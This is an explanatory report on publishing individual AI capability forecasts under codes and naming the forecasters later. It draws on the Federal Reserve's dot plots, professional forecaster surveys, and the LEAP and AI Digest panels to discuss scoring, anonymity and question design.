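# Publishing individual AI capability forecasts, scoring them, and naming the forecasters later

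## What it means to publish individual forecasts and name the forecasters later

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of how likely AI systems are to be able to do a defined task by a given date. Governments, companies and researchers plan around these forecasts, but they mostly see them as group figures, such as the median of a panel or the average of a survey. With delayed naming, an organiser instead publishes each person's probability or range, withholds the forecasters' names for a period fixed in advance, and then releases them. By then many of the outcomes are known, so readers can see who was right.

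### A forecast that someone can check

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a suitable question. In April and May 2026 the institute, which runs forecasting surveys, asked a panel to forecast the longest "80% time horizon" that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The measure comes from METR, which tests frontier AI models. METR gives a model tasks that take a skilled human different lengths of time, then fits a curve to the model's success rate. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

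When the survey opened on 20 April, the record stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (someone whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the panel expected for the whole year had arrived in under three weeks. Anyone who answered on 9 May had a much easier question than someone who answered on 21 April, which is one reason to publish the date of each forecast along with the number.

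The same question can also be asked in yes/no form: will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least four hours by 31 December 2026? One forecaster says 70% and another says 20%. In January somebody uses the written criteria to decide what happened, which forecasters call resolving the question. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists what the criteria for a forecast about an AI disaster must specify: the condition under which the forecast applies, the outcome and its minimum severity, the deadline, which places and people count, and the part the AI model must have played. A benchmark question doesn't need all of these. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so if a question's threshold is that high, measurement error might decide the answer.

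The forecasts people care about most tend to be much harder to check. The institute also asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. Nobody can score these long-range forecasts in 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends tracking people's accuracy on milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the long-range views of those who do well.

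### What a reader of the median cannot see

Someone who wants only a single number should probably take the median forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the panel behind the questions above, cites a large literature in which the aggregate forecast is more accurate than most of the individual ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 with the survey's organisers. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median was much less accurate for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at $16 billion against an outcome of $30.4 billion.

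A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Suppose 40 people answer the four-hour question. If they agree, they might all give probabilities between 45% and 55%, with half of them on each side of 50%. If they are split into two camps, 20 might say 10% and the other 20 might say 90%. The median can be exactly 50% in both cases, even though nobody in the split group believes 50%.

Suppose the answer turns out to be yes. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and lower is better. The median scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and would have scored the same if the answer were no. In the split panel, the people who said 90% score 0.01 and the people who said 10% score 0.81. Half the panel understood something that the other half did not, and the median does not show this.

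Real panels do look like this. Murphy and colleagues asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. For questions where people gave a range, the paper pools everyone's distribution and splits the total variance in two:

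Var(X) = E[Var(X | i)] + Var(E[X | i])

Here X is the quantity people forecast and i is the forecaster. The term E[Var(X | i)] is the average of each person's own uncertainty, and Var(E[X | i]) is the disagreement between people's mean forecasts. Across the questions, this disagreement made up 51% of the total variance. A wide band around a median looks much the same whether the experts are each unsure or disagree with each other.

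Publishing quartiles or a full histogram, as many surveys do, partly fixes this, because readers can see the camps. But they can't see whether the same people are in each camp from one question to the next. Suppose that on each of 20 questions, 20 panelists say 10% and the other 20 say 90%, and 16 of the questions resolve yes. If the same 20 people say 90% every time, their average Brier score is (16 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.17, while the others average 0.65. If people instead pick a camp by tossing a coin for each question, everyone should average about 0.41, and nobody has special knowledge. The 20 histograms are identical in both cases.

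Epoch AI needed each respondent's linked answers to compare long-range expectations with accuracy on the year's benchmarks. Half of the survey's respondents expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They forecast the benchmarks no better than respondents with later dates. Their mean score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the rest, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

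### Four ways to handle the name

An organiser who publishes individual forecasts has four main options for handling names. The organiser can publish the names with the forecasts, replace each name with a persistent identifier (a code that links all of that person's answers), omit the names and leave each person's answers unlinked, or publish the names later.

Readers can check the most when a forecaster is named at publication. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster writing under her own name on the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th to 80th percentile range was roughly 15 to 40 hours. A month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called the forecast much too conservative because METR had by then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Readers can see her number,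 its date, her reasons and her change of mind, and they know that she now works at METR, whose measurements will determine whether the forecast was right.

The same post shows the downside. She had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, and several people in the forecasting field told her that this seemed a bit high. The criticism was mild, but it came within weeks, long before anyone could know who was right, and a junior employee at an AI company might hear similar criticism from a manager.

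Naming forecasters also does not guarantee that their forecasts are scored independently. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, published a self-assessment in February 2026. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the assessment put actual progress at about two-thirds of the expected pace and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. The forecasters deserve credit for doing this in public, but they were scoring their own forecasts.

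If each forecaster has a persistent identifier but no published name, readers can work out forecaster 17's complete record without learning who forecaster 17 is. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs its quarterly survey of economic forecasters this way. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, each panellist has a confidential number, the same for every variable, and the bank lists recent contributors separately and makes no exceptions to anonymity. A reader could see, for example, that forecaster 17 had been too optimistic about growth for years, but not whether forecaster 17 works for a bank with something to sell. Forecasters still risk re-identification, where someone works out their name from their answers or from other information. Each linked answer makes this a little easier, because someone with unusual views on six questions is easier to recognise than someone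 with an unusual view on one.

If the organiser also removes the links between a forecaster's answers, someone who recognises one answer cannot use it to find the others. This makes the forecaster about as safe as a published forecast allows. The US Federal Reserve's "dot plot" works this way when it is first published. The Federal Reserve's *Timelines of Policy Actions and Communications* records that since January 2012 the central bank has published a chart of what its individual policymakers assume about the appropriate level of interest rates. Each policymaker appears as an unlabelled dot, so readers can see how far apart the dots are but cannot follow one dot from meeting to meeting. The Federal Reserve's rules provide for naming the policymakers years later. If an organiser never released names or links, no forecaster would build up a public record, and careless or brilliant forecasts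 would not affect anyone's public reputation.

With delayed naming, forecasts are first published under a persistent code for each forecaster, and the names are released later. A person or organization must keep the list matching codes to people and release it on schedule. The Federal Reserve uses a version of this for its policymakers' economic projections, which include the interest-rate projections known as the dots. Madigan (2016), in *Proposed Change to Schedule for Release of Individually Attributed SEP Projections*, an internal memo, describes the rule then in force, under which individual projections came out under numeric codes after five years and the names followed after ten. Once the names are out, readers can check everything they could have checked with immediate naming, including whether a forecaster's public statements at the time matched the forecast they submitted.

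When forecasters are named later, readers can compare each person's forecast with the outcome. Someone who said 80% when the boss was saying 20% may find that reassuring if they turn out to be right, but if they are wrong, their name is published alongside the evidence against them. Forecasters could also be identified earlier than planned. Madigan warned in a memo that once enough policymakers had given themselves away, outsiders could match codes to people by elimination.

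Forecasters have to commit to the naming rule before anyone knows the scores. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast the results of research studies, hides names on its leaderboards by default but lets users show theirs. Someone who can look up their rank first has an incentive to show their name only if they rank well. Readers of such a leaderboard learn the names of some successful forecasters but very little about how often well-known people do badly.

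If 40 forecasters each answer 20 yes/no questions a year about AI capabilities, they produce 800 individual forecasts a year. If the organiser publishes the forecasts immediately under codes and releases the names after two years, each forecaster will have at most 40 scorable answers when the first names come out, and fewer if some questions are still open.

Even a small panel has a problem if its forecasters always keep the same codes. A list showing who made the two-year-old forecasts would also show who made last week's, so new forecasts would no longer be anonymous for any period. A panel that plans to continue would have to issue new codes for each round, and readers could not link one round to another until the names were published.

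### Who would use the records

Policymakers choosing advisers are the most obvious users of named forecasts. Murphy and colleagues note that policymakers routinely consult experts but can't directly judge a forecast about 2040 in time to act on it, and suggest looking at who has been accurate over the short run. This requires names, because policymakers can't consult a forecaster they can't identify. It also requires short-run accuracy to carry over to long-run questions, which nobody has shown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls this an open problem, and Epoch AI's null result is a reason for caution, since a year of benchmark questions did not separate people who expect human-level AI by 2030 from those who expect it later.

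Researchers can use codes alone to test whether accuracy persists from year to year, or whether people who are bullish about benchmarks are also bullish about revenue. If the organiser adds a broad label such as "works at an AI company", researchers can also test whether insiders forecast better. With names, they could also compare a forecast with what the same person wrote, said or earned elsewhere.

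Naming forecasters is meant to let the public hold them accountable. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people currently have an incentive to make vague predictions, because anyone who commits to a number can be shown to be wrong, and that the most influential people face almost no accountability. The post proposes a website that would gather predictions from interviews and podcasts and add them to each person's record, with or without their consent. Delayed naming requires consent first, which is fairer but leaves out people who refuse. The post also warns that with any public record, readers may defer to the top forecasters, who are themselves deferring to each other, and that someone could build up a good record and then use it to mislead people at a critical moment.

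None of this is unique to AI, but it is more urgent there, partly because the forecasts are so far apart. The institute's median expert puts AGI at 2050, while half of the respondents in Epoch AI's analysis expected something at least as demanding by 2030. According to Murphy and colleagues, the heads of leading AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The definitions and samples differ (AI Digest recruited its respondents mostly through X and its own newsletter), but definitions are unlikely to account for a gap of twenty years.

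Many of the best-informed people also work for companies with a stake in the answer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This is one writer's retrospective, and it includes his own forecasts, so it is weaker evidence than a tournament with rules set beforehand. But if he is even roughly right, neither a general forecasting record nor the absence of a financial interest was a good guide to who would be accurate about AI, and one would have to judge forecasters individually.

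Employees of the leading AI laboratories are hard to recruit as forecasters. When Murphy and colleagues built their panel, these employees made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. The reason isn't clear from these figures, but lab employees may be short of time, bound by confidentiality, or wary of putting a number on their employer's prospects. A promise to withhold names for two years would somewhat reassure the wary ones, but it might also lose people who respond only because they expect to remain anonymous permanently.

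## How economic surveys, central banks and expert panels handle names

Economists have collected individual forecasts for decades, and designers of a scheme for AI forecasts can borrow from several working examples. For each, it helps to know what the organiser publishes, whether readers can link a person's answers over time, who holds the names, and when they become public, if ever.

### Surveys that publish codes

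The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed has run it since 1990. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) puts the average panel under the Philadelphia Fed at around 40 people. The bank lists contributors by name but never reveals which ID number belongs to whom.

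When a forecaster changes jobs, the bank has to decide whether their identification number moves with them or stays with the old employer. It decides based on whether the forecast seems to belong more to the firm or to the individual. An AI panel would probably face this choice often, because researchers move between laboratories, universities and evaluation groups. If the number stays with the laboratory, a ten-year record could be the work of four different people.

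The bank also keeps its survey window short. The Philadelphia Fed says it sends out the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of GDP, gives panellists about ten days to reply, and releases the results about three days later. It doesn't track when each panellist made their projections. This probably does little harm to forecasts of quarterly GDP, but it could do a lot to forecasts of AI, because a result like METR's for Mythos can arrive mid-survey.

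The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since January 1999, with a little under 60 respondents on average. It lists the respondents and their institutions, and tracks each person's answers across surveys under an identification number, but doesn't publicly match the numbers to the names. Clements and colleagues explain that such numbers also let researchers study whether some forecasters are consistently more contrarian or more uncertain than others. Neither survey gives researchers much other information about the forecasters. The American data show whether a forecaster's company is in financial services, if the bank knows, and the European data include no forecaster characteristics.

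The Livingston Survey, a twice-yearly survey of economists that the Philadelphia Fed also runs, follows broadly the same model, with individual answers under codes.

Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly newsletter, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists print forecasters' names beside their numbers. Readers can track each forecaster's record from the first issue, and nobody has to keep a list of names secret. But the forecasters, many of whom work for banks and consultancies, know that clients and rivals will see their numbers immediately, which may affect what they forecast.

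### What the Federal Reserve publishes straight away

The US Federal Reserve comes closest to delayed naming. Four times a year, each participant in its interest-rate meetings submits projections for growth, unemployment and inflation, along with the interest rate they consider appropriate. There are 19 participants when every post is filled: the seven members of the Board of Governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks.

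A 1978 law requires the Federal Reserve to publish economic projections, and the Fed has published summaries since 1979, at first twice a year. In November 2007 it moved to a quarterly schedule and extended the forecasts by a year. It added the "dot plot" of individual interest-rate projections on 25 January 2012 and medians in September 2015.

The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) is typical of what readers now get on the day of release. It gives the median, the full range, and a "central tendency" that excludes the three highest and three lowest projections. Each policymaker's interest-rate projection appears as an unnamed dot, rounded to the nearest eighth of a percentage point. Histograms show the spread of the other projections, and how many policymakers think that uncertainty is unusually high or that the risks lean one way.

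Until late 2020 the Fed held much of this material back for three weeks. In an internal memo, *Recommended Changes to the Summary of Economic Projections*, Meade (2020) complained that journalists and investors largely ignored the material when it arrived and concentrated on the dots, which they'd had since the day of the meeting and which convey nothing about uncertainty. From December 2020 the Fed released all the charts and tables at once and dropped the written commentary, which Meade called "quite formulaic". If people lose interest in three weeks, an organiser who releases forecasters' names after two years will have to work hard to get people to read them.

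The secretariat of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed's rate-setting body, collects the projections and keeps the list that matches numbers to names. Under the timetable Meade describes, policymakers could change their numbers until 7 p.m. the evening before the meeting's second day. Even the policymakers receive each other's projections only as a compilation without names.

### When the Fed releases the names

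According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, the Fed waits ten years to release the names for projections made from 2007 to 2015. For projections made from March 2016 onwards, it releases the numbered projections after five years, together with the key that matches the randomised participant numbers to names.

The Fed shortened the delay because the old rule had started to affect its policymakers unequally. Some mentioned their own projections during meetings or referred to their region in the accompanying written comments. Readers could identify them when the transcripts and comments came out after five years, while their colleagues were supposed to stay unnamed for another five.

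Madigan advised the Fed against cutting the revealing passages from the transcripts or asking policymakers to say less about their forecasts in public, because he thought the public should be able to see how policymakers discuss the economy. He recommended releasing everyone's names after five years, so that all policymakers would know the timing when they submitted their projections. He sent the memo on 11 January 2016, gave the committee until 19 January to raise concerns, and proposed starting with the March meeting.

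The new rule didn't apply to older projections, which the Fed kept under the ten-year rule in force when policymakers made them. As a result, the names behind the March 2016 projections were due in 2021, while those behind the September 2015 projections weren't due until 2025. This is untidy, but an organiser who shortened the delay on forecasts already submitted would be breaking a promise, and forecasters would have good reason not to trust the next promise.

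The Fed was less careful at first. According to Madigan, the secretariat told the committee about the proposed release schedule in November 2008, a year after the Fed first published projections in the new format. Forecasters in the first few rounds therefore submitted their numbers before seeing the schedule.

The five-year lag is also approximate. The Fed says it releases transcripts and projections after "about" five years, and Madigan's memo was stamped for release in January 2022, six years after he wrote it. A forecaster deciding whether to join an AI panel would want a specific date.

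Someone at the Fed who makes an embarrassing forecast today has a good chance of still being in the job when the delay ends and the public learns who made it. Of the 17 people who submitted projections in September 2015, ten were still submitting them in September 2020.

### New numbers for every meeting

The Federal Reserve gives its policymakers new numbers for each meeting, so revealing who made the old projections doesn't reveal who made the latest ones. In the Fed's keys for 2015, Jerome Powell, then a member of the Board of Governors, was number 15 in June and number 2 in September. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed, went from 10 to 1.

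The numbers therefore link a person's answers within one meeting but not between meetings. Readers can see that the person who expected the highest unemployment also expected the weakest growth, but they need the keys to see whether the same person was pessimistic three months later. For a panel that asks 20 questions in each round, linking answers within a round would be enough to study how people's views fit together.

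The keys also handle job changes better than the Philadelphia Fed does, because they give each participant's name along with the institution. John Williams appears under the San Francisco Reserve Bank in 2015 and the New York Reserve Bank in 2020, so readers can link his projections from both jobs. Blake Prichard submitted the Philadelphia projection in June 2015, and Patrick Harker submitted it in September. Tracking only the institution would have merged their records.

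### What the names add

Readers who waited can match names to the Federal Reserve's projections from September 2020. The Federal Reserve's 44-page compilation (2020) lists every projection under a number, with each person's risk ratings and written comments. Its *Key for Participant Numbers Used in the Anonymous Projections Package* (2020) gives the name for each number.

On the day of the meeting, the public learned that growth projections ran from −5.5% to 1.0% for 2020 and from 0% to 5.5% for 2021. Outsiders could not tell that the lowest figure for 2020 and the highest for 2021 came from the same person, or that this person was Powell, who by then chaired the Fed. He expected a much deeper fall and a much stronger recovery than most of his colleagues. Investors would have been keen to know this at the time, which is presumably one reason for withholding it.

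In the interest-rate dots for the end of 2023, 13 of the 17 policymakers thought the appropriate rate would still be 0.13%, the midpoint of the range in force when they made their projections. Two chose 0.38%, one 0.63% and one 1.38%. The published central tendency left out the highest dot, which appeared unlabelled on the chart and belonged to Randal Quarles, a member of the Board of Governors. The Fed's target range was 5.25% to 5.5% by the end of 2023, so Quarles came closest but was still about four percentage points too low.

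The dots don't show that Quarles was the best forecaster in the room, because the Fed states that they are judgments about appropriate policy, not forecasts of the most likely outcome. For the growth and inflation projections, each person assumes that the Fed will follow the policy he or she prefers. If the committee outvotes someone, that person's forecast may miss for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. Policymakers also submit single figures without probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score from them. A question about what METR will report by December avoids these problems, provided the forecaster gives a probability and has no influence over the result.

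Naming forecasters also adds little information when they all make similar errors. All 17 policymakers projected 2022 inflation of between 1.5% and 2.2% on the measure the Fed uses, but it exceeded 5%. The best and worst forecasts differed by only 0.7 percentage points, far less than the error they shared. A panel of AI forecasters could make a similar shared error, and ranking its members afterwards would mostly reward whoever happened to be at the right end of a narrow range.

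The key also shows who left questions unanswered. According to the public summary, one participant gave no longer-run projections for growth, unemployment or the interest rate. That participant is number 2 in the compilation, and the key lists number 2 as James Bullard of the St. Louis Reserve Bank. An organiser who wants forecasters to answer difficult questions could do the same, since they may skip fewer if they know readers will eventually see who skipped.

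The Federal Reserve posts the individual projections in the same archive as its meeting transcripts, so readers can also compare someone's forecast with what they said in the meeting.

### The older forecasts and Romer's dataset

The Fed releases the named forecasts behind its older twice-yearly summaries after a ten-year delay. It was already doing this before any of its quarterly projections were ten years old. When the twice-yearly summaries first came out, the public saw only the highest and lowest forecast for each variable and a narrower range that left out the three highest and three lowest.

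The economist David Romer turned this archive into a dataset researchers could use. In *A New Data Set on Monetary Policy*, Romer (2010) described the individual members' forecasts of output growth, inflation and unemployment, suggested ways to extend the data, and took a first look at how members differed. The dataset originally covered February 1992 to July 1998. Each July, the members forecast both the current year and the next.

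Researchers kept using these forecasts long after the policy decisions they had informed. *The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members* (Marquez and Kalfa, 2021) presented new evidence a decade after Romer's paper. This is encouraging for a designer, because the Fed only had to keep the records and release them, and outsiders did the analysis. The delay is discouraging, because a 2010 paper about forecasts from the 1990s could help historians and economists but couldn't help anyone decide whose advice to take in 1999.

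### A chair who stopped submitting a dot

The Fed's system depends on policymakers agreeing to submit projections. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that the new chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit one of his, the interest-rate path, at the June 2026 meeting. The chart showed 18 dots for 19 policymakers.

The chair's missing projection mattered more than usual because it would have broken a tie. Business Standard's *A new US Fed* reports that nine of the 18 policymakers projected at least one rate increase that year. Mint's *Five takeaways from Kevin Warsh’s first meeting as Fed chairman* notes that none had done so in March.

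Warsh thinks Fed officials should communicate less, and Business Standard describes him as worried that policymakers can become prisoners of their own words. Releasing names later doesn't fully address this worry. A person who has written down a number may feel bound by it even if nobody else knows whose it is, and a chair has to expect people to try to guess.

Warsh also announced five task forces, including one on the Fed's communications, which might lead to changes in the projections. The Fed has continued to publish the dots. Bureaucracy Times' *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (2026), a blog post about the September meeting, discusses a new set and criticises Warsh for still not submitting his own. A blog is weaker evidence than the Reuters report on June.

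An AI panel would be more exposed to this kind of refusal than the Fed, whose forecasters already work for it. If the head of an AI laboratory agrees to forecast for two years and then stops, the organiser can't do much except say publicly that they stopped. It would be sensible for the organiser to tell forecasters at the start that it will do this.

### Expert panels that keep the names permanently

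Structured expert judgment is a family of methods for getting numerical estimates from specialists when data are scarce, for example about dam failures or the spread of a disease. In the protocol associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts give ranges for the quantities of interest and for test questions whose answers the study team knows or will soon learn. The team scores each expert on the test questions and can give more weight to the experts who do well.

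Like the Philadelphia Fed, a study using Cooke's method lists its experts but does not publicly match them to their answers. Readers can judge whether the panel was well chosen, and can see that, say, expert 4 did badly on the test questions, without learning who expert 4 is. This suits a study whose main product is a combined estimate, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which expert to consult.

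The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave his forecasters confidentiality too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and he reported how different kinds of expert had performed. One of his best-known findings is that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be less accurate. This gave readers a reason to be more sceptical of famous pundits in general, but without names they couldn't tell which ones had forecast poorly.

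Keeping the experts anonymous was probably justified, as prominent people had little to gain from joining a study that might embarrass them by name. But it meant that experts were accountable only as a group in the most famous study of expert forecasting, and each could assume that the others were the problem.

| Body | What it publishes first | Can readers link answers over time? | Who holds the names | When the names come out |
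|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Individual forecasts under codes, with a separate list of recent contributors | Yes | Philadelphia Fed | Never |
| European Central Bank survey | Individual forecasts under codes, with a separate list of respondents | Yes | European Central Bank | No public release |
| Livingston Survey | Individual forecasts under codes | Yes | Philadelphia Fed | No public release |
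| Blue Chip and *Wall Street Journal* surveys | Individual forecasts with names | Yes, by name | No secret list | At publication |
| Fed's older twice-yearly forecasts | Highest, lowest and a trimmed range | Only after the names come out | Federal Reserve | After ten years |
| Fed's quarterly projections, 2007 to 2015 | Group summaries, plus unnamed interest-rate dots from 2012 | Only after the names come out | Committee's secretariat | After ten years, with numbered projections after five |
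| Fed's quarterly projections since March 2016 | Group summaries and unnamed interest-rate dots | Only after the names come out | Committee's secretariat | After five years |
| Cooke's protocol | A list of experts, and answers not matched to names | Within one study | Study team | No public release |
| Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* | Results for groups of experts | No | Tetlock | No public release |

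## How AI forecasting projects handle names and scores today

AI forecasting projects already collect most of the data needed to tell which individuals are accurate. The largest expert panel described here reports its results by group. Other projects rank individuals publicly, but usually under usernames, or under real names only if the forecaster agrees.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, LEAP, in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and 12 of them had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential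 people in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run a survey roughly every month for at least three years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey, which closed on 10 June 2026. Each survey has five or six questions, so a panellist who answers everything makes at least 60 forecasts a year. But panellists drop out, and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, and by another 4% between the second and the third. Anyone running a scheme that named people after two years would have to decide how to treat someone who answered six questions and left.

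Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters receive half as much. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90, so they earn at most about $227 and $56 an hour, respectively. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, using scores that reward people for reporting what they believe. Many earlier surveys of AI researchers paid participants the same amount regardless of accuracy.

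Panellists also write a rationale for each forecast. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words, and almost half of the superforecasters' exceeded 100. The institute awards prizes for the best rationales, which people and language models judge together, and it keeps the judging criteria secret so that panellists can't tailor their writing to them. It plans to highlight some good rationales publicly and is looking for ways to display others without compromising the writers' privacy.

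The Forecasting Research Institute's reports give medians, quartiles and comparisons between groups, and quote from the rationales without naming the writers. The institute links each person's answers internally. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from its first survey about how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. It could match the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are small, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Readers can't tell who changed their mind, or whether those people had forecast well on other questions.

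The institute has also linked people's answers across studies, in an analysis that didn't require names. Murphy and colleagues found earlier forecasting records for 832 of the members of the public, based on 24 short-term questions about things like Meta's share price and the temperature in May. They split these people into a more accurate group and a less accurate group of equal size, and compared the groups' views on AI. The groups showed no statistically significant difference on half of 68 forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more progress on 22%. At least among the public, skill at general forecasting questions wasn't consistently associated with expecting more or less AI progress.

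As questions resolve, the institute intends to identify especially accurate forecasters within each group, show panellists their own past performance, and see whether the feedback helps. Murphy and colleagues don't mention publishing the accurate forecasters' names when they describe this plan. They want to know whether people whose short-run forecasts are accurate hold different views about the long run. An earlier study by the institute found no such relationship, and they expect to test for it much more precisely once questions resolve in 2027 and 2030.

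The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy results for individual panellists yet, but one of the median expert's forecasts was soon too low. In the fourth survey, from November and December 2025, the institute asked for the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, which was already above the forecast for 2026.

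A reader commenting on the report pointed out that the test had only 15 programming problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five, and each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. The previous leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. The median expert was still wrong about the score, but forecasts of 14% and 33% differed by about three problems. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it was "excited to identify" the most accurate forecasters on questions like this, but it would need many such questions to identify them reliably.

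LEAP would be a good candidate for delayed naming. It already has prominent forecasters, links between their answers, written resolution criteria, and an organiser who computes scores. The main obstacle is consent. People who joined a panel that reports by group may not want their individual records published, so the institute would probably have to ask each of them again or apply delayed naming only to new forecasts.

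### A vote share that the institute reported as a probability

Publishing someone's forecast under their name is fair only if the organiser describes the forecast correctly. The institute got this wrong with one of its questions in 2025 and corrected the mistake after members of the public complained.

In its first survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute reported the 23% figure as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

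*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no better option than this scenario, and the critic worried that labelling it "slow" would raise everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that people only had to pick the best match, and that others had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

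The critic then noticed a more basic problem, that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". She should answer 23%, although she thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another panellist thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. He should also answer 23%, which in his case does equal the probability that most of the panel will choose it. The institute asked for a forecast of the share who would choose "rapid" and reported it as though it were the probability that "rapid" would turn out to be the right description. The two are only sure to match if everyone expects the panel to be unanimous, which would be odd to expect of a panel that disagrees this much.

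By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A forum writer called titotal had helped to persuade it, and explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute deserves credit for making the change within weeks. If it had also published individual answers with names, though, a researcher who answered 23% could have been quoted as giving rapid progress a 23% chance, when she had been asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario and might have thought it close to impossible herself.

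The panellists who forecast the vote will also cast the votes. One vote hardly matters on a panel of about 300, but on a panel of 40 it is worth 2.5 percentage points. A forecaster who knows that their name will be published next to their score has a reason to vote in the way that moves the result towards their forecast.

The wording of a question can greatly change the forecasts people give, even when the organiser reports them correctly. The forum post cites a 2023 survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An individual's forecast is very hard to interpret without the exact question, so organisers should store and publish the two together.

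Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, made a different complaint in February 2026 or soon after. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that the institute's short summary of the fifth survey gave a very different impression from the full report. The dispute was about whether AI systems will overtake the best human forecasters, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. If the institute published the individual forecasts, even with codes in place of names, readers could settle more of such disputes themselves.

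### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey for 2025 that anyone could enter. The survey ended in a public leaderboard that names forecasters only if they agreed. Epoch AI counts 421 forecasters, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 413. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, worked on the survey with AI Digest. About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to automating AI research.

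The group forecast FrontierMath almost perfectly and badly underestimated revenue. Its other results were mixed:

| Question | Level at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
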